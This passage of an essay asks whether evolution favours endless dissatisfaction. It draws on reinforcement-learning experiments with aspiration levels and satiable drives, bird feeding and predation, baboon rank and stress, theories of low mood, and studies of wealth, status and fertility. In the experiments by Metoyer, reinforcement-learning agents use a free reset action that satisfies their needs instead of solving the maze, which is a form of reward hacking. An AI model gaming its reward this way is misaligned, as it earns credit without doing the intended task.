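Moving food hurts the standard agent for a different reason. While the agent sits on the food, its estimate of the value of staying there climbs towards 100, the discounted sum of an endless reward of 1 per step. When the food disappears, each step on the empty square lowers the estimate by only 0.1% at a learning rate of 0.1, so the agent can wait there for hundreds of steps. The comparison-only agent's estimate never rises above 5, because it gets a reward of only 0.05 for each step on the food. Once the food is gone, that estimate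 falls by about 0.1 per step and reaches zero in about 50 steps.

Adding the expectation part makes the agent leave even sooner. Its estimate for the food square settles at about 1.04, and once the food is gone, the square falls short of both the agent's expectation and its aspiration. This is the study's best support for the idea that fading pleasure is useful, because an agent whose pleasure had not grown too large was quicker to leave a square that no longer had food.

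### Aspirations that are too high

The best aspiration level was 0.9 in the world where the agent could stay on the food, but only 0.05 where it restarted after each meal. These levels are close to what the agents earned per step, about 0.84 and 0.06. That fits Rayo and Becker's model, in which the best standard is the expected result of a good choice. An agent with an aspiration of −0.1 would probably never find the food, because every empty square would exceed its aspiration. When the aspiration was too high, every square fell far below it, and the agent also learned a worse route.

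The problem was worse on a 13 × 13 grid, where food was much harder to find. Agents without the comparison part collected very little. The comparison-only agent collected 103, and adding expectation raised this to 130. To find out why, Dubey and colleagues simplified the grid so that every meal sent the agent back to the start. The start gave no food, so each return made it look worse, and the agent eventually avoided the food because eating led back there. From the square next to the food, the agent took three steps to reach a meal that was one step away. The expectation part prevented this because an agent that already expects the start to be bad is not disappointed when it returns there.

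Lowering the aspiration by 10% halfway through life also helped, but it is unclear how much. The paper describes this agent as better than the one with expectation and comparison but reports the same average score, 145.15, for both.

### Many similar options

In further experiments without the grid, agents chose repeatedly among ten options with random payoffs. The best option paid 1 on average. When the others averaged between −1 and 0.9, an agent with a fixed aspiration of 3.5 collected 4,649 over 5,000 choices, compared with 4,384 for the standard agent. Dissatisfaction made random choices unnecessary, whereas the standard agent, at its best setting, chose at random one time in ten for its whole life, which alone lowered its total by about 470.

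Dissatisfaction did not help when the other nine options averaged between 0.87 and 0.97. The dissatisfied agent collected a reward of 4,786, and the standard agent collected 4,792. But with an aspiration of 3.5, the dissatisfied agent's subjective reward was about −2.5 per choice.

The result closest to the popular idea of ever-growing wants came when the payoffs of all ten options drifted constantly. An agent with a fixed aspiration earned less in total than one with none (30,880 against 32,220). The best agent earned 34,609 and raised its aspiration by 0.005 after every choice. Its aspiration rose from 1.5 to 26.5, while it earned about 6.9 per choice on average, so it became less satisfied even as it outperformed the others.

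Under this learning rule, a rising target helps because the agent judges the option it is using by today's target, while its estimates for neglected options date from when the target was lower. Those options therefore look better the longer it ignores them, so it goes back to check them. A contented agent that grew more curious about options the longer it neglected them would do much the same.

### Dissatisfaction and optimism

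The standard agents were weak opponents because they started with every estimate at 0 and could explore only by acting at random. In the first ten-option test, an agent that adds a bonus to options it has seldom tried collected 4,876, more than any of the agents with aspirations. It did worse than those agents after a sudden reshuffle of the payoffs, which it was not designed to handle.

The standard agent could also have started with optimistic estimates. Subtracting 0.95 from every reward lowers the long-run value of every action by 0.95/(1 − 0.99) = 95. An agent that does this and starts its estimates at 0 therefore makes the same choices as a standard agent that starts its estimates at 95. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) showed in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* that subtracting a constant from the reward is equivalent to starting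 with optimistic estimates, and that it greatly sped up learning in their own grid world.

*The pursuit of happiness* reports that, in its supplementary tests, comparing rewards with an aspiration level did more than starting with optimistic estimates. This is hard to accept if the aspiration level is fixed, because adding 95 to every estimate turns the learning rule of one kind of agent into that of the other. It is true if the aspiration level changes during the agent's life, because no single set of starting estimates can imitate that change.

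Like the two hunters described earlier, the dissatisfied agent and the optimistic one are equally favoured by selection if they behave alike. The dissatisfied agent keeps moving because everything it has tried falls short, while the optimistic one does so because it expects great things from whatever it hasn't tried. The grid-world results show that a learner benefits from a push towards the unfamiliar, but they don't show that selection would favour discontent over optimism as the source of that push.

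Whether the successful agents were less happy depends on what counts as happiness in a program. Dubey and colleagues equate it with the subjective reward, which they acknowledge is simplistic. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, object that adding a constant to every reward leaves the agent's problem unchanged, so it shouldn't make the agent happier. They instead define happiness as the prediction error, which is essentially the bracketed term in the learning rule above. By that definition, the dissatisfied agent and its optimistic twin are equally happy at every step, and any agent that has fully learned how its world works has an expected happiness of zero.

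Daswani and Leike also compared the definitions with reports from 18,420 people who played a gambling game on their phones. Reported happiness had a correlation of 0.56 with prediction error and 0.59 with total reward, so the data don't establish which definition is better.

### What the designer supplied

The agents did not have to discover how dissatisfied to be, because the researchers picked the best settings for them. The researchers also appear to have compared the best agents of each type on the same 100 grids they had used to choose them, which inflates the scores of every type. It inflates the comparison agents' scores most, because they had one more setting to tune. The gap of 775 in the simplest world is still far too large to be due to luck.

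A more serious limitation is that nothing reproduced or died. An agent lost one unit of reward to poison, whereas an animal exploring unfamiliar ground may be killed. The study therefore supports the step from discontent to effort, and under some conditions the step from effort to resources, but it does not test whether more resources lead to more descendants. The best aspiration levels also differed so much between worlds that a single inherited level would often be badly wrong. Selection would have to favour a level that adjusts to circumstances rather than one that is always high.

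### Wants that can be sated

An aspiration level is a complaint that never goes away unless the world improves. Hunger is different, because eating stops it for a while. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested rewards of this second kind. The main task was a small maze in which the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5, grew with time and fell when the agent did the relevant thing. The agent received a reward equal to the fall in

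D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

where h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the levels of the needs. Since D starts at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 and can't go below zero, an agent can never earn more than 0.75 from satisfaction in one attempt at the maze. It earned a separate reward for reaching the goal.

This reward helped a great deal as long as the agent had to work to satisfy its needs. When the needs grew slowly, the agent learned the maze in all 20 training runs, compared with 11 of 20 when it was rewarded only for reaching the goal. Metoyer then added an action that set all the needs to zero at once. Across four settings, the agent learned the maze in only 2 of 80 runs with this shortcut, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second maze, it learned in none of the 20 runs with the shortcut and all 20 without it.

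The agents with the shortcut collected over 90% of the available satisfaction, but less than half the total reward they could have had by using the shortcut once or twice and then solving the maze. Their behaviour stayed close to random. Metoyer suggests, without having tested it, that an agent acting at random already presses the reset often enough to keep its needs low, and that this obscures the rare reward for reaching the goal. A penalty of 0.1 for each press restored success to 20 out of 20, while a penalty of 0.01 achieved only 3 out of 20.

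This gives the popular argument some support, because an agent that could satisfy itself without doing anything useful did worse than one with no satisfaction to seek. But the agents that did best could be fully satisfied, as long as they did something useful. This evidence suggests that Thag's problem would be that he can enjoy the hunt again just by remembering it.

Metoyer also tested whether needs that keep coming back make an agent explore more, and found that they did not. Agents with returning needs first solved the maze after a median of 311,832 steps, compared with 283,424 for agents whose needs never returned. The useful part was the one-off reward for subgoals, such as picking up the key. When Metoyer removed those rewards and left only the need for new views, the agents learned less well than agents with a simple novelty bonus, solving the maze in at most 11 of 20 runs, compared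 with 17 of 20.

When needs returned quickly, growing from empty to full in only 30 steps, 18 of 20 runs in the first maze ended with the agent repeatedly picking up the key instead of using it. This behaviour did not last in the second maze, and it disappeared from the first when Metoyer changed one setting of the learning method. The experiments show that a want can be useful without being endless, but they don't contradict the grid-world results, because none of these agents had an aspiration level.

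### Letting the rewards evolve

A follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), replaced the human designer with a search that resembles breeding. Each candidate was a set of drives towards four events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. The search could vary each drive's strength, how much one event relieved it and how fast it returned. It tried ten candidates in each of 12 rounds, focusing on settings similar to those that had already helped agents learn two training tasks.

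Of the four drives the search finally selected, only the drive for new views returned after being satisfied. The other three rewarded the agent once per attempt. On a task not used in the search, agents with these drives scored 0.457 on a scale of learning success from 0 to 1, compared with 0.004 for agents with no drives. Agents given a hand-designed reward specific to the key and the locked door scored 0.768. The best of 120 random candidates did about as well as the selected set on the training tasks but scored only 0.298 on the new one. Because this comparison uses only one winner from each search method, it can't show which method is better in general.

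The selected drives also worked badly when Metoyer gave agents a free reset that had been absent during the search. The agents' score on one of the training tasks fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 that agents with no drives scored on it. The search had selected drives only for worlds in which agents had to do something to feel satisfied.

Even in the grid world, a program ranked the candidates and chose the winner. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) simulates agents that reproduce and die without a program selecting them. Each agent inherits its parent's reward function with small mutations, learns during its life to obtain what it finds rewarding, and dies of hunger or old age. A reward function spreads only if the agents that carry it leave more offspring. But the rewards that evolve are for food and movement, so the simulation doesn't show whether a high aspiration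 level would spread.

*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that in such a population the best reward function may never settle. Each agent is part of the others' environment, so when its neighbours learn new behaviour, the best reward for it changes too. An aspiration level that works well among contented neighbours may be too high or too low once they all strive for more.

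## When it pays an animal to stop

A small bird that flies out for one more seed may be killed by a hawk, a risk the simulated learners did not face. When seeking more can be fatal, an animal eventually does better to stop, and selection should favour animals that stop at about the right time.

### How much a small bird should eat

Small birds in winter should benefit from an endless appetite if any animal does. Tits and chickadees weigh between 8 and 20 grams, according to *Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae*, and a small body loses heat quickly because its surface is large for its weight. The birds have to find enough food in a short day to stay warm through a long night, when insects and seeds are scarcest.

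Fat protects birds against hunger, but a bird exposes itself to predators while it collects the food, and the extra weight then makes it slower to escape. According to the trade-off theory of fat storage, which *Winter body mass and over-ocean flocking as components of danger management* applies to shorebirds, the best reserve is therefore the one that gives the bird the highest chance of surviving both hunger and predators.

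Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a tit that eats only the bare minimum has a 40% chance of starving during the winter, and each extra hour of feeding per day halves that chance. Each extra hour also brings a 2% chance that a hawk kills it before spring. With h extra hours a day, its chance of surviving the winter is

S(h) = (1 − 0.4 × 0.5ʰ) × 0.98ʰ

| Extra hours of feeding a day | Chance of starving | Survival if each hour adds a 2% hawk risk | Survival if each hour adds a 6% hawk risk |
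|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 20% | 78.4% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 10% | 86.4% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 5% | 89.4% | 78.9% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 89.9% | 76.1% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 89.3% | 72.5% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 88.0% | 68.6% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 84.9% | 60.9% |

The first extra hour of feeding cuts the risk of starving by 20 percentage points. The fifth cuts it by little more than one point but adds about two points of danger from hawks, so the bird should stop after four. Where hawks are three times as dangerous, it should stop after two, and a bird that feeds for eight extra hours is hardly more likely to survive than one that feeds for none. A harsher winter makes longer feeding worthwhile. If the risk of starving without extra feeding were 80%, the bird should feed for five extra hours instead of four at the lower hawk risk.

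### Great tits and sparrowhawks

Real tits behave much like this. Gosler, Greenwood and Perrins (1995), in *Predation risk and the cost of being fat*, tracked the body mass of British great tits from 1950 onwards, while the numbers of their main predator, the sparrowhawk, changed markedly. The tits carried less fat when sparrowhawks were present. Gosler and colleagues found that individual tits had adjusted their own weight, so the difference was not simply due to hawks catching the fattest birds. In a later paper, *Strategy and constraint in the winter fattening response to temperature*, Gosler concluded from theory, field data and experiments that great tits carry an optimal amount of fat, which is less than the most they could carry.

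Hawks may not be the only cause of the long-term change. *Long‐term declines in winter body mass of tits throughout Britain and Ireland* links falling weights to climate change, since a bird needs less fat in reserve in a mild winter. This explanation relies on the same trade-off, but having two possible causes makes it harder to tell from historical records how much of the change was due to hawks.

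*Diurnal mass gain strategies and perceived predation risk* reports an experiment that avoids this problem. Wild great tits were shown model sparrowhawks, and individual birds were weighed automatically through the day. In response to the models, the tits put on weight later in the day. A bird that does this is light and agile all morning, but it goes hungry if the food runs out in the afternoon. The result shows that tits treat fat as a burden when hawks are about, but not that they eat less overall.

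*Testing the mass-dependent predation hypothesis* (2003) reports that the blackbirds that fed fastest carried the smallest winter reserves. This is probably because a bird that can replace its fat quickly needs less of it. The popular argument would lead us to expect the best foragers to store the most.

### Eating enough and eating as much as possible

So far, food has only kept the bird alive, but some animals can also turn extra food into extra offspring. Schoener (1971), in *Theory of Feeding Strategies*, distinguished energy maximisers, which gain by taking in as much energy as possible, from time minimisers, which gain by meeting their needs in as little time as possible. A female that turns every extra meal into eggs is close to an energy maximiser, whereas a male that eats only enough to keep defending his territory is closer to a time minimiser.

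Suppose a time minimiser and an energy maximiser both have eight hours of daylight, and the time minimiser needs 60 kilojoules a day. If they gain 10 kilojoules an hour, the time minimiser feeds for six hours and the energy maximiser for eight. If the rate doubles, the time minimiser stops after three hours, while the energy maximiser still feeds for eight and takes in 160 kilojoules instead of 80. Both feed as fast as they can until they stop, so an observer who watched for only an hour might think they were equally greedy.

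The popular argument depends on every animal being an energy maximiser. A time minimiser that craved more food would spend hours foraging that it needs for defending its territory or finding mates, and so would leave fewer offspring.

### More to lose

Past success can also make further risks less worthwhile. Reinhardt (2002), in *Asset protection in juvenile salmon*, describes Clark's principle that animals should avoid predators more carefully as they build up assets, meaning whatever will help them reproduce later.

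To see why, suppose an animal that stays in cover can expect A offspring over the rest of its life. A feeding trip would raise that number by g, but it carries a probability m of death. The trip is worthwhile only if

(1 − m)(A + g) > A, which means g > mA / (1 − m)

If a trip carries a 1% risk of death, an animal that expects two offspring should go if the trip adds more than about 0.02 of an offspring. One that expects ten should go only if it adds more than 0.10. A trip that adds 0.05 is therefore worth the risk only for the first animal. Similarly, Thag, the contented hunter of the popular story, may be right to stay in his cave while he still has most of a mastodon to eat.

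Clark's second prediction is that animals should generally accept more danger as the feeding season goes on. A young salmon loses less by dying in autumn than it would at the same size in spring, because it has less growth still to come. But the first prediction implies more caution by autumn, because a salmon that has fed all summer has more to protect.

Asset protection depends on gains that don't grow with the assets. If the trip raised A by a fixed percentage, A would cancel out of the inequality, and animals with many assets should take the same risks as those with few. A fat tit gains little from another seed, but a herd of cattle may grow in proportion to its size, so a cattle owner who has done well has less reason to stop than the tit does.

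### The cost of the top rank

Animals also strive for rank, and in *Life at the Top*, Gesquiere and colleagues (2011) measured some of the physical strain this causes in wild baboons at Amboseli in southern Kenya. They tested 4,543 samples, collected over nine years from 125 adult males in five groups, for glucocorticoids. These stress hormones release energy in a crisis but can weaken the immune system if their levels stay high.

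Higher-ranked males generally had lower levels of stress hormones, but the alpha, or top male, had levels similar to those of males ranked ninth to fourteenth. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reported that alphas had 10% more glucocorticoid than the second-ranked males, or betas. The regression in the original paper implies a gap of about 9.5%, if it uses logarithms to base ten. Males who had held both ranks also had higher levels in their months as alpha than in their months as beta.

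Alphas had 17% more hostile encounters than betas and spent 29% more time guarding fertile females, so either activity could have explained the gap. A later study of 204 males over 14 years suggested that it was the guarding. According to Duke University's *Being a Ladies’ Man Comes at a Price for Alpha Male Baboons* (2025), stress hormones rose with the time a male spent monopolising females but not with how often he threatened other males. A guarding male has to stop eating whenever the female walks away, and alphas also had low levels of a thyroid hormone, a sign that they were burning more energy than they ate. Alphas in this study had 6% more glucocorticoid than the other males as a group, which included the stressed males at the bottom of the hierarchy.

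Over the longer term, high rank seems to speed up ageing. Anderson, Johnston and colleagues (2021), in *High social status males experience accelerated epigenetic aging in wild baboons*, estimated the age of baboons from chemical marks on their DNA. Alphas appeared on average almost 11 months older than they were, and males' estimated ageing tended to speed up as they rose in rank and slow down as they fell. High rank may also shorten life, but this is less certain. Campos, Villavicencio and colleagues (2020), in *Social bonds, social status and survival in wild baboons*, estimated that a male one standard deviation above the usual rank for his age had a 13% higher risk of death at any given age, but their 95% interval included no effect. They knew of only 41 deaths among 277 males, while another 107 males had disappeared. They had stronger evidence linking close bonds with females to a 28%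 lower risk of death.

The drawbacks of high rank also differ between species. Among wild chimpanzees at Ngogo, high-ranking males carried more kinds of parasitic worm, but *The costs of dominance* found no significant link between rank and the stress hormone cortisol.

High rank is the best predictor of a male baboon's reproductive success, so this evidence doesn't show that he would leave more descendants by settling for second place. But his situation doesn't improve steadily as he rises. He can expect less stress when he moves from fifth to second, but more when he moves from second to first. Alphas also often get fewer matings than their rank alone would predict, and betas slightly more.

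### Giving up as an adaptation

Randolph Nesse (2009), in *Explaining depression*, argues that natural selection shaped both high and low mood to regulate how much effort people and other animals invest. Rapid progress towards a goal raises mood, which encourages more effort and risk-taking. When progress stalls, low mood makes the individual hold back and look for another approach. If nothing works, low mood makes it give up the goal, which frees its effort for something else.

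One of Nesse's examples is Charnov's marginal value theorem, a rule for when to leave a patch of food. Suppose a berry bush yields 10 berries in the first minute, then 7, 4 and 2, and the next bush is two minutes away. An animal that leaves after two minutes collects 17 berries every four minutes, or 4.25 a minute. A third minute would yield only 4, which is below that average, so it should leave. If the next bush is five minutes away, it should stay for three minutes. Restlessness therefore helps an animal only where bushes are close together.

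Sometimes no other patch is worth visiting, and an animal does better to stop. Bumblebees use more energy to fly as the evening cools, and they stop for the night once they are using more than they collect. Rats in the Porsolt test, which researchers use to identify possible antidepressants, swim in a container of water and eventually stop. Nesse points out that the rats then float, which saves their strength, although researchers usually interpret the stopping as helplessness. Rats on antidepressants swim for longer, so in the wild they would drown sooner.

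Nesse cites studies of people whose distress rises as a goal such as having children becomes unattainable, then falls abruptly once they give it up. People who find it easier to abandon unreachable goals are less prone to low mood. This may be because giving up protects them, or because people who are rarely low find it easier to give up. Nesse says his specific proposals need much more work before anyone can consider them confirmed.

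Nesse distinguishes ordinary low mood from serious depression, which he regards as a disease. Nettle (2003) places this view among "dysregulation" theories, which explain depression as the failure of a useful mechanism. Nesse also reviews researchers who think low mood evolved mainly to make the losers of status contests yield, so that the winners stop attacking them. That would be another case in which selection favours stopping.

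If Nesse is right, a gap between what we have and what we want can either increase or reduce effort, and the popular argument covers only the increase. He cites work by Carver and Scheier in which mood depended mainly on how fast people were approaching a goal, and much less on how much they already had. A hunter who lacks meat but keeps finding fresh tracks should press on, while one who has found nothing for a week should probably try something else.

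The claim may still be right about some people. Nesse accepts that those who struggle especially hard to avoid failure may be more successful on average, and that this may be why selection has not removed their greater risk of depression. But he also lists extreme ambition among the causes of depression, because it can leave people dissatisfied even with exceptional achievements.

### Which mistake costs more

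Even if there is a best time to stop, animals can't judge it perfectly. *Are we bound to be unhappy?* (2018), a blog post inspired by the pessimist philosopher David Benatar, argues that evolution therefore favours dissatisfaction, because an animal that is satisfied too early stops doing what keeps it alive, while one that is dissatisfied for too long just keeps doing it.

The reasoning resembles what Nesse calls the smoke detector principle. An animal that flees from a snapping twig wastes a few calories if there was no lion, but if there was one and it stayed, it may die. It should therefore put up with many false alarms. The same reasoning applies to an animal deciding whether to go on looking for food. Let p be the probability that continuing is the right choice, L the loss if it wrongly stops, and C the loss if it wrongly continues. It should continue when

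pL > (1 − p)C, which means p > C / (C + L)

In the case the blog post describes, wrongly stopping is nine times as harmful as wrongly continuing, so the animal should continue whenever there is more than a 10% chance that continuing is right. But if wrongly continuing is 99 times as harmful as wrongly stopping, because a hawk may be waiting, the animal should continue only when that chance is above 99%.

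The winter tit shows how large a bias this can justify. Suppose it can't judge its needs exactly, and is equally likely to feed two hours more or two hours less than it aims to. At the lower hawk risk, its average chance of survival is 87.2% if it aims for four extra hours, 88.0% if it aims for five and 87.4% if it aims for six. It should therefore aim too high, as the blog post suggests, but only by one hour.

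Now suppose every hour after the fourth falls at dusk, when an owl hunts, and carries a 20% risk of death instead of 2%. A bird that makes no mistakes should still feed for four extra hours. The bird that makes mistakes should now aim for three, which gives it a 75.6% chance of survival, compared with 72.5% if it aims for four.

Being satisfied too easily therefore harms an animal more when extra effort is safe and takes little energy, and a missed opportunity is hard to make up for, than when extra effort can be fatal and the animal can return to the same food tomorrow. The blog post's example is also weaker than it seems. An animal that relaxes after finding food, and so loses it to thieves or lets it rot, needs to guard and store what it has, which is different from going out to find more.

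The post also argues that evolution should favour too much fear over too little, for much the same reason. But a frightened bird stays under cover, so the rule that makes it fearful also makes it stop feeding.

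## Do wealth and rank bring more descendants?

A top-ranked male baboon is under more strain than the male just below him and may die sooner, but he can still leave more descendants if his rank brings him enough matings. To find out whether rank and wealth lead to more descendants, researchers have to count offspring. They have done this for dozens of mammal species and for human populations from Amazonian villages to Sweden.

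### How resources become offspring

A parent with stored food or many allies is more likely to survive a famine or an illness. Wealth and rank can also attract mates, let an individual breed earlier, and help keep its young alive. The young may then inherit land, cattle or rank, which helps them breed too.

*Why Do Men Seek Status?* (von Rueden, Gurven and Kaplan 2011) compared some of these routes among the Tsimane of Amazonian Bolivia. Men who would probably win a fight had more children within marriage than other men their age. So did men with influence in the community, and fewer of their children died. Allies supported both kinds of men, but nobody gave them extra food. According to *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, the most important route was probably that influential men married women who had their first child younger.

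Extra resources usually bring smaller and smaller gains. Ross, Hooper and colleagues (2023), in *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals*, describe this with a number called the fitness elasticity. If W is the number of surviving offspring and R is the amount of resources, then

W = cRᵏ

where c is a constant and k is the elasticity. If k is 0, resources make no difference, and if k is 1, doubling them doubles the number of offspring. If k is 0.5, a family needs four times as much land to raise twice as many children.

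A man can partly escape these diminishing returns by marrying several women. Suppose a couple with one unit of land raises three children. The table shows how many children a neighbour with four units has if he divides his land equally among his wives.

| Wives of the richer man | Children if k = 0.5 | Children if k = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 11.2 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 12.0 |

When k is 0.5, the richer man has twice as many children as his neighbour if he has one wife, and four times as many if he has four. Each of his four wives lives on one unit of land and raises three children, as the neighbour's wife does. Polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, therefore increases the number of children that wealth brings to men, but not to women. It also leaves some men without a wife. *Bateman's principles and human sex roles* compares 18 populations and finds that the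 number of children varied more among men, relative to women, in the nine polygynous populations than in the six monogamous ones.

When k is 0.9, three more wives add only 1.6 children, which may not be worth what it takes to win and keep them. In Ross and colleagues' model, polygyny is common where men's resources are very unequal but matter little for raising young, and it disappears where those resources matter a great deal. Using records of 80,223 people in 90 societies, they also found that reproductive inequality differs less between the sexes in humans than in most of the 49 other mammal species they examined. They attribute this mainly to children's heavy dependence on both parents, but also to monogamy and to the limited extent of polygyny where people practise it.

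### Rank among primates and other mammals

Majolo and colleagues (2012), in *Fitness-Related Benefits of Dominance in Primates*, combined 94 studies of 25 primate species. Dominant males mated more often and fathered more offspring than subordinate males. Dominant females lost fewer infants in the first year, but they did not get significantly more food. They also seemed to give birth more often, but this advantage disappeared once the analysis accounted for similarities between closely related species.

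For males, the link can be strong. Von Rueden and Jaeggi (2016), in *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies*, reanalysed 53 results on male rank and mating success in nonhuman primates. They estimated an average effect of 0.80 on a scale that stretches larger correlations, which is equivalent to an ordinary correlation of about 0.66.

Matings don't always produce offspring, however, and the top male's share of the offspring can vary widely even within a species. A study cited in *Relationship between dominance hierarchy steepness and rank-relatedness of benefits in primates* (Huang, Arlet and colleagues, 2024) found that the top male in wild crested macaques fathered between 29% and 100% of the infants, depending on the group and the year. Huang and colleagues compared food, matings, births and infant survival across 27 species to test whether dominant animals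 gain more in steeper hierarchies, where they win their fights more reliably. They found no such effect, so an animal that already wins most of its fights may gain little by winning nearly all of them.

*The effect of dominance rank on female reproductive success in social mammals* (Shivani, Huchard and Lukas, 2022) combined 444 results from 86 species. The average effect of rank on reproductive success was between 0.22 and 0.27 by one method and slightly higher by another. The true effect is probably smaller, because statistically significant results appeared to be about four times as likely to be published as clearly non-significant ones. But the effect remained positive in the larger studies, which this bias affects less.

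High-ranking females benefited most from starting to breed earlier, and least from the survival of their infants. Shivani and colleagues found no sign that rank mattered more where food was scarce, as it should have if it helped mainly by giving females food. Rank also helped captive females about as much as wild ones. It mattered most in species such as meerkats, where a single dominant female suppresses the breeding of the others in her group and gains from this even if she eats no more than they do.

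These studies mostly observe ranks instead of assigning them, so they can't fully separate the effect of rank from that of health. A strong female may win her fights and raise more young because she is strong, and she might have raised just as many at a lower rank.

### Wealth and status before industry

The anthropologist Monique Borgerhoff Mulder reported in 1987 that among the Kipsigis, who farm and herd in Kenya, men with more land had more wives and more surviving children. A Kipsigis groom's family pays for the bride partly in livestock, so wealth helps a man marry. Land is a better test of the effect of wealth than strength or hunting skill would be, because it depends less on health: a sickly man can inherit a large farm. But a healthy man may find it easier to enlarge his farm, so health could still explain part of the link between land and family size.

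Von Rueden and Jaeggi combined 288 results from 46 studies of men in 33 nonindustrial societies. They counted four things as status: physical size and strength, hunting ability, material wealth and political influence. The average effect was 0.19, with a 95% interval of 0.09 to 0.31. It varied with the marriage system and with the measure of reproductive success:

| What the study measured | Societies with polygyny | Monogamous societies |
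|---|---|---|
| Surviving children | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| All children born | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Success in finding mates | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Survival of children | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Wife's health, fertility or productivity | 0.00 | 0.15 |

High-status men had more surviving children mainly because they fathered more, and only slightly because fewer of their children died. In monogamous societies, they had healthier or more productive wives, perhaps because a man who can marry only once uses his status to make a better match.

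Status has a much weaker effect in men than rank has in male monkeys and apes. Even in polygynous societies, it accounts for less than 4% of the variation in men's success at finding mates, compared with about 44% in the other primates. The largest correlation in the table, 0.30 for surviving children, is about as strong as each of the three links in the earlier example, which together gave a correlation of less than 0.03.

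Status didn't have a clearly larger effect once people had farms and herds to accumulate. The effect was 0.18 for foragers, 0.17 for people who garden with simple tools and 0.18 for farmers with ploughs. It was 0.29 for herders, but this estimate rests on only 15 results and doesn't differ significantly from the others. Von Rueden and Jaeggi suggest that landowners may have fewer children to avoid dividing the inheritance too far. They also note that an average over all men can miss a few rulers with enormous numbers of descendants.

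The effect can also differ between societies that live in similar ways. Yanomamö warriors in the Amazon had more surviving children than other men, but Waorani warriors did not.

Health could explain part of the link between status and reproduction in these studies. Von Rueden and Jaeggi found that the results did not depend on whether the original analyses had allowed for men's age, but they had no similar check for health. Some of their measures of status, such as strength, also partly reflect health. Among the Tsimane, high-status men have fewer respiratory illnesses and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol. Status may protect their health, unlike in alpha baboons, or healthy men may find it easier to gain status.

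*Survival of the Richest* (Clark and Hamilton, 2006) used English wills from 1585 to 1638 to compare men's wealth with how many children they had. The richest men left twice as many children as the poorest. Because the economy was hardly growing, many children of the rich must have ended up poorer than their parents. For example, if a man divided 100 acres equally among four children, each would get 25.

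A will records what a man owned and who his heirs were, but not how healthy he was, and a man who survived to old age had more time both to save and to have children. Wills also provide little evidence about the very poorest, since a man with nothing to leave had little reason to make one.

### After birth rates fell

By the middle of the nineteenth century, rich and poor families in England had similar numbers of children. As birth rates fell across Europe and beyond, the rich often came to have fewer. In 1986 Daniel Vining observed that high-status families no longer turned their greater resources into more children (recounted in Liu and Lummaa, 2013), and he argued that this was the central problem for attempts to explain human behaviour by natural selection.

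Gary Becker, who also helped develop the happiness model described earlier, offered one explanation. Raising a child takes time as well as money. A higher wage helps a parent afford more children, but it also increases the earnings given up to care for each one. If a child needs 5,000 hours of a parent's care, a parent who earns £10 an hour gives up £50,000, while one who earns £40 gives up £200,000.

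Hillard Kaplan's explanation bears more directly on the popular argument. He suggests that selection made people strive for wealth and status because these once led to more surviving children. Today nearly all children survive, and parents can spend almost without limit on preparing each one to compete for jobs. People who strive for wealth and status may therefore have fewer children so that each can do well. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists another possible explanation, that contraception has separated sex from reproduction, so a desire for sex no longer reliably leads to children.

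Von Rueden and Jaeggi note that in several modern societies wealthier men still have slightly more children, largely because poorer men are more often childless. One study they cite, by Daniel Nettle and Thomas Pollet in 2008, found this pattern among British men, but British women with higher incomes had fewer children.

A woman's income can be misleading, though, because it often falls when she has a child. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part II* finds that American women with higher typical incomes had fewer children, but that white women with more net worth had more. Low income in the year just before a birth was more closely linked to the birth than low income two or three years earlier, which suggests that some women earned less because they were having children.

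Kolk (2022), in *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing*, reduced this problem by using Swedish registers to add up people's incomes between the ages of 20 and 60. The study covered people born from 1940 to 1970. Men with higher lifetime incomes had more children in every birth cohort. Among women born in the 1940s, those with little or no income had the most children, but in later cohorts such women had the fewest.

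Kolk explains in *Income and fertility* that most of the difference came from the low incomes of childless people. Lifetime incomes were highest for people with two to four children and somewhat lower for the fewer than 1.5% who had five or more. These incomes include state benefits for parents. Without the benefits, the results for men were similar, but richer women had fewer children in all but the youngest group, born in the 1970s.

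Adding up lifetime income doesn't show what caused the difference. Fathers may earn more because they have children to support, and poor health can reduce both a man's income and his chances of finding a partner. Kolk cites earlier research in which intelligence, education, marriage, income and number of children tended to rise together among Swedish men. Comparing brothers removes some of these influences, because brothers share a family background. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* did this and found that men in the lowest category of ability had 0.58 fewer children than men with an IQ of 100, while those in the highest category had 0.14 more. Family background can't explain the whole pattern for ability, but it might still explain the pattern for wealth. Comparing brothers also doesn't rule out the influence of health, since one brother may be healthier than another.

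Sweden also supports working parents unusually well, and other countries differ. *Salaries, degrees, and babies* finds that Japanese men with university degrees were more likely to have children than men without them in every group studied except the oldest. It also finds that among women born between 1956 and 1970, those with degrees were less likely to have children. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* reports that in a group of Chilean women who lived through the fall in birth rates, those of higher social position had fewer children.

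### Do fewer, richer children pay off later?

Some theorists reply that small families may leave more descendants in the long run. Parents who have fewer children can give each a better start, and their richer grandchildren and later descendants might then have more children of their own. But a couple with two children instead of four begins with half as many descendants. To catch up over the next four generations, the smaller family's descendants would need to average about 19% more children each than the larger family's in every generation.

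In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested this with 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929. They knew the social class of each baby's parents and how many children those parents had, and they used Swedish registers to follow the babies' descendants until 2009.

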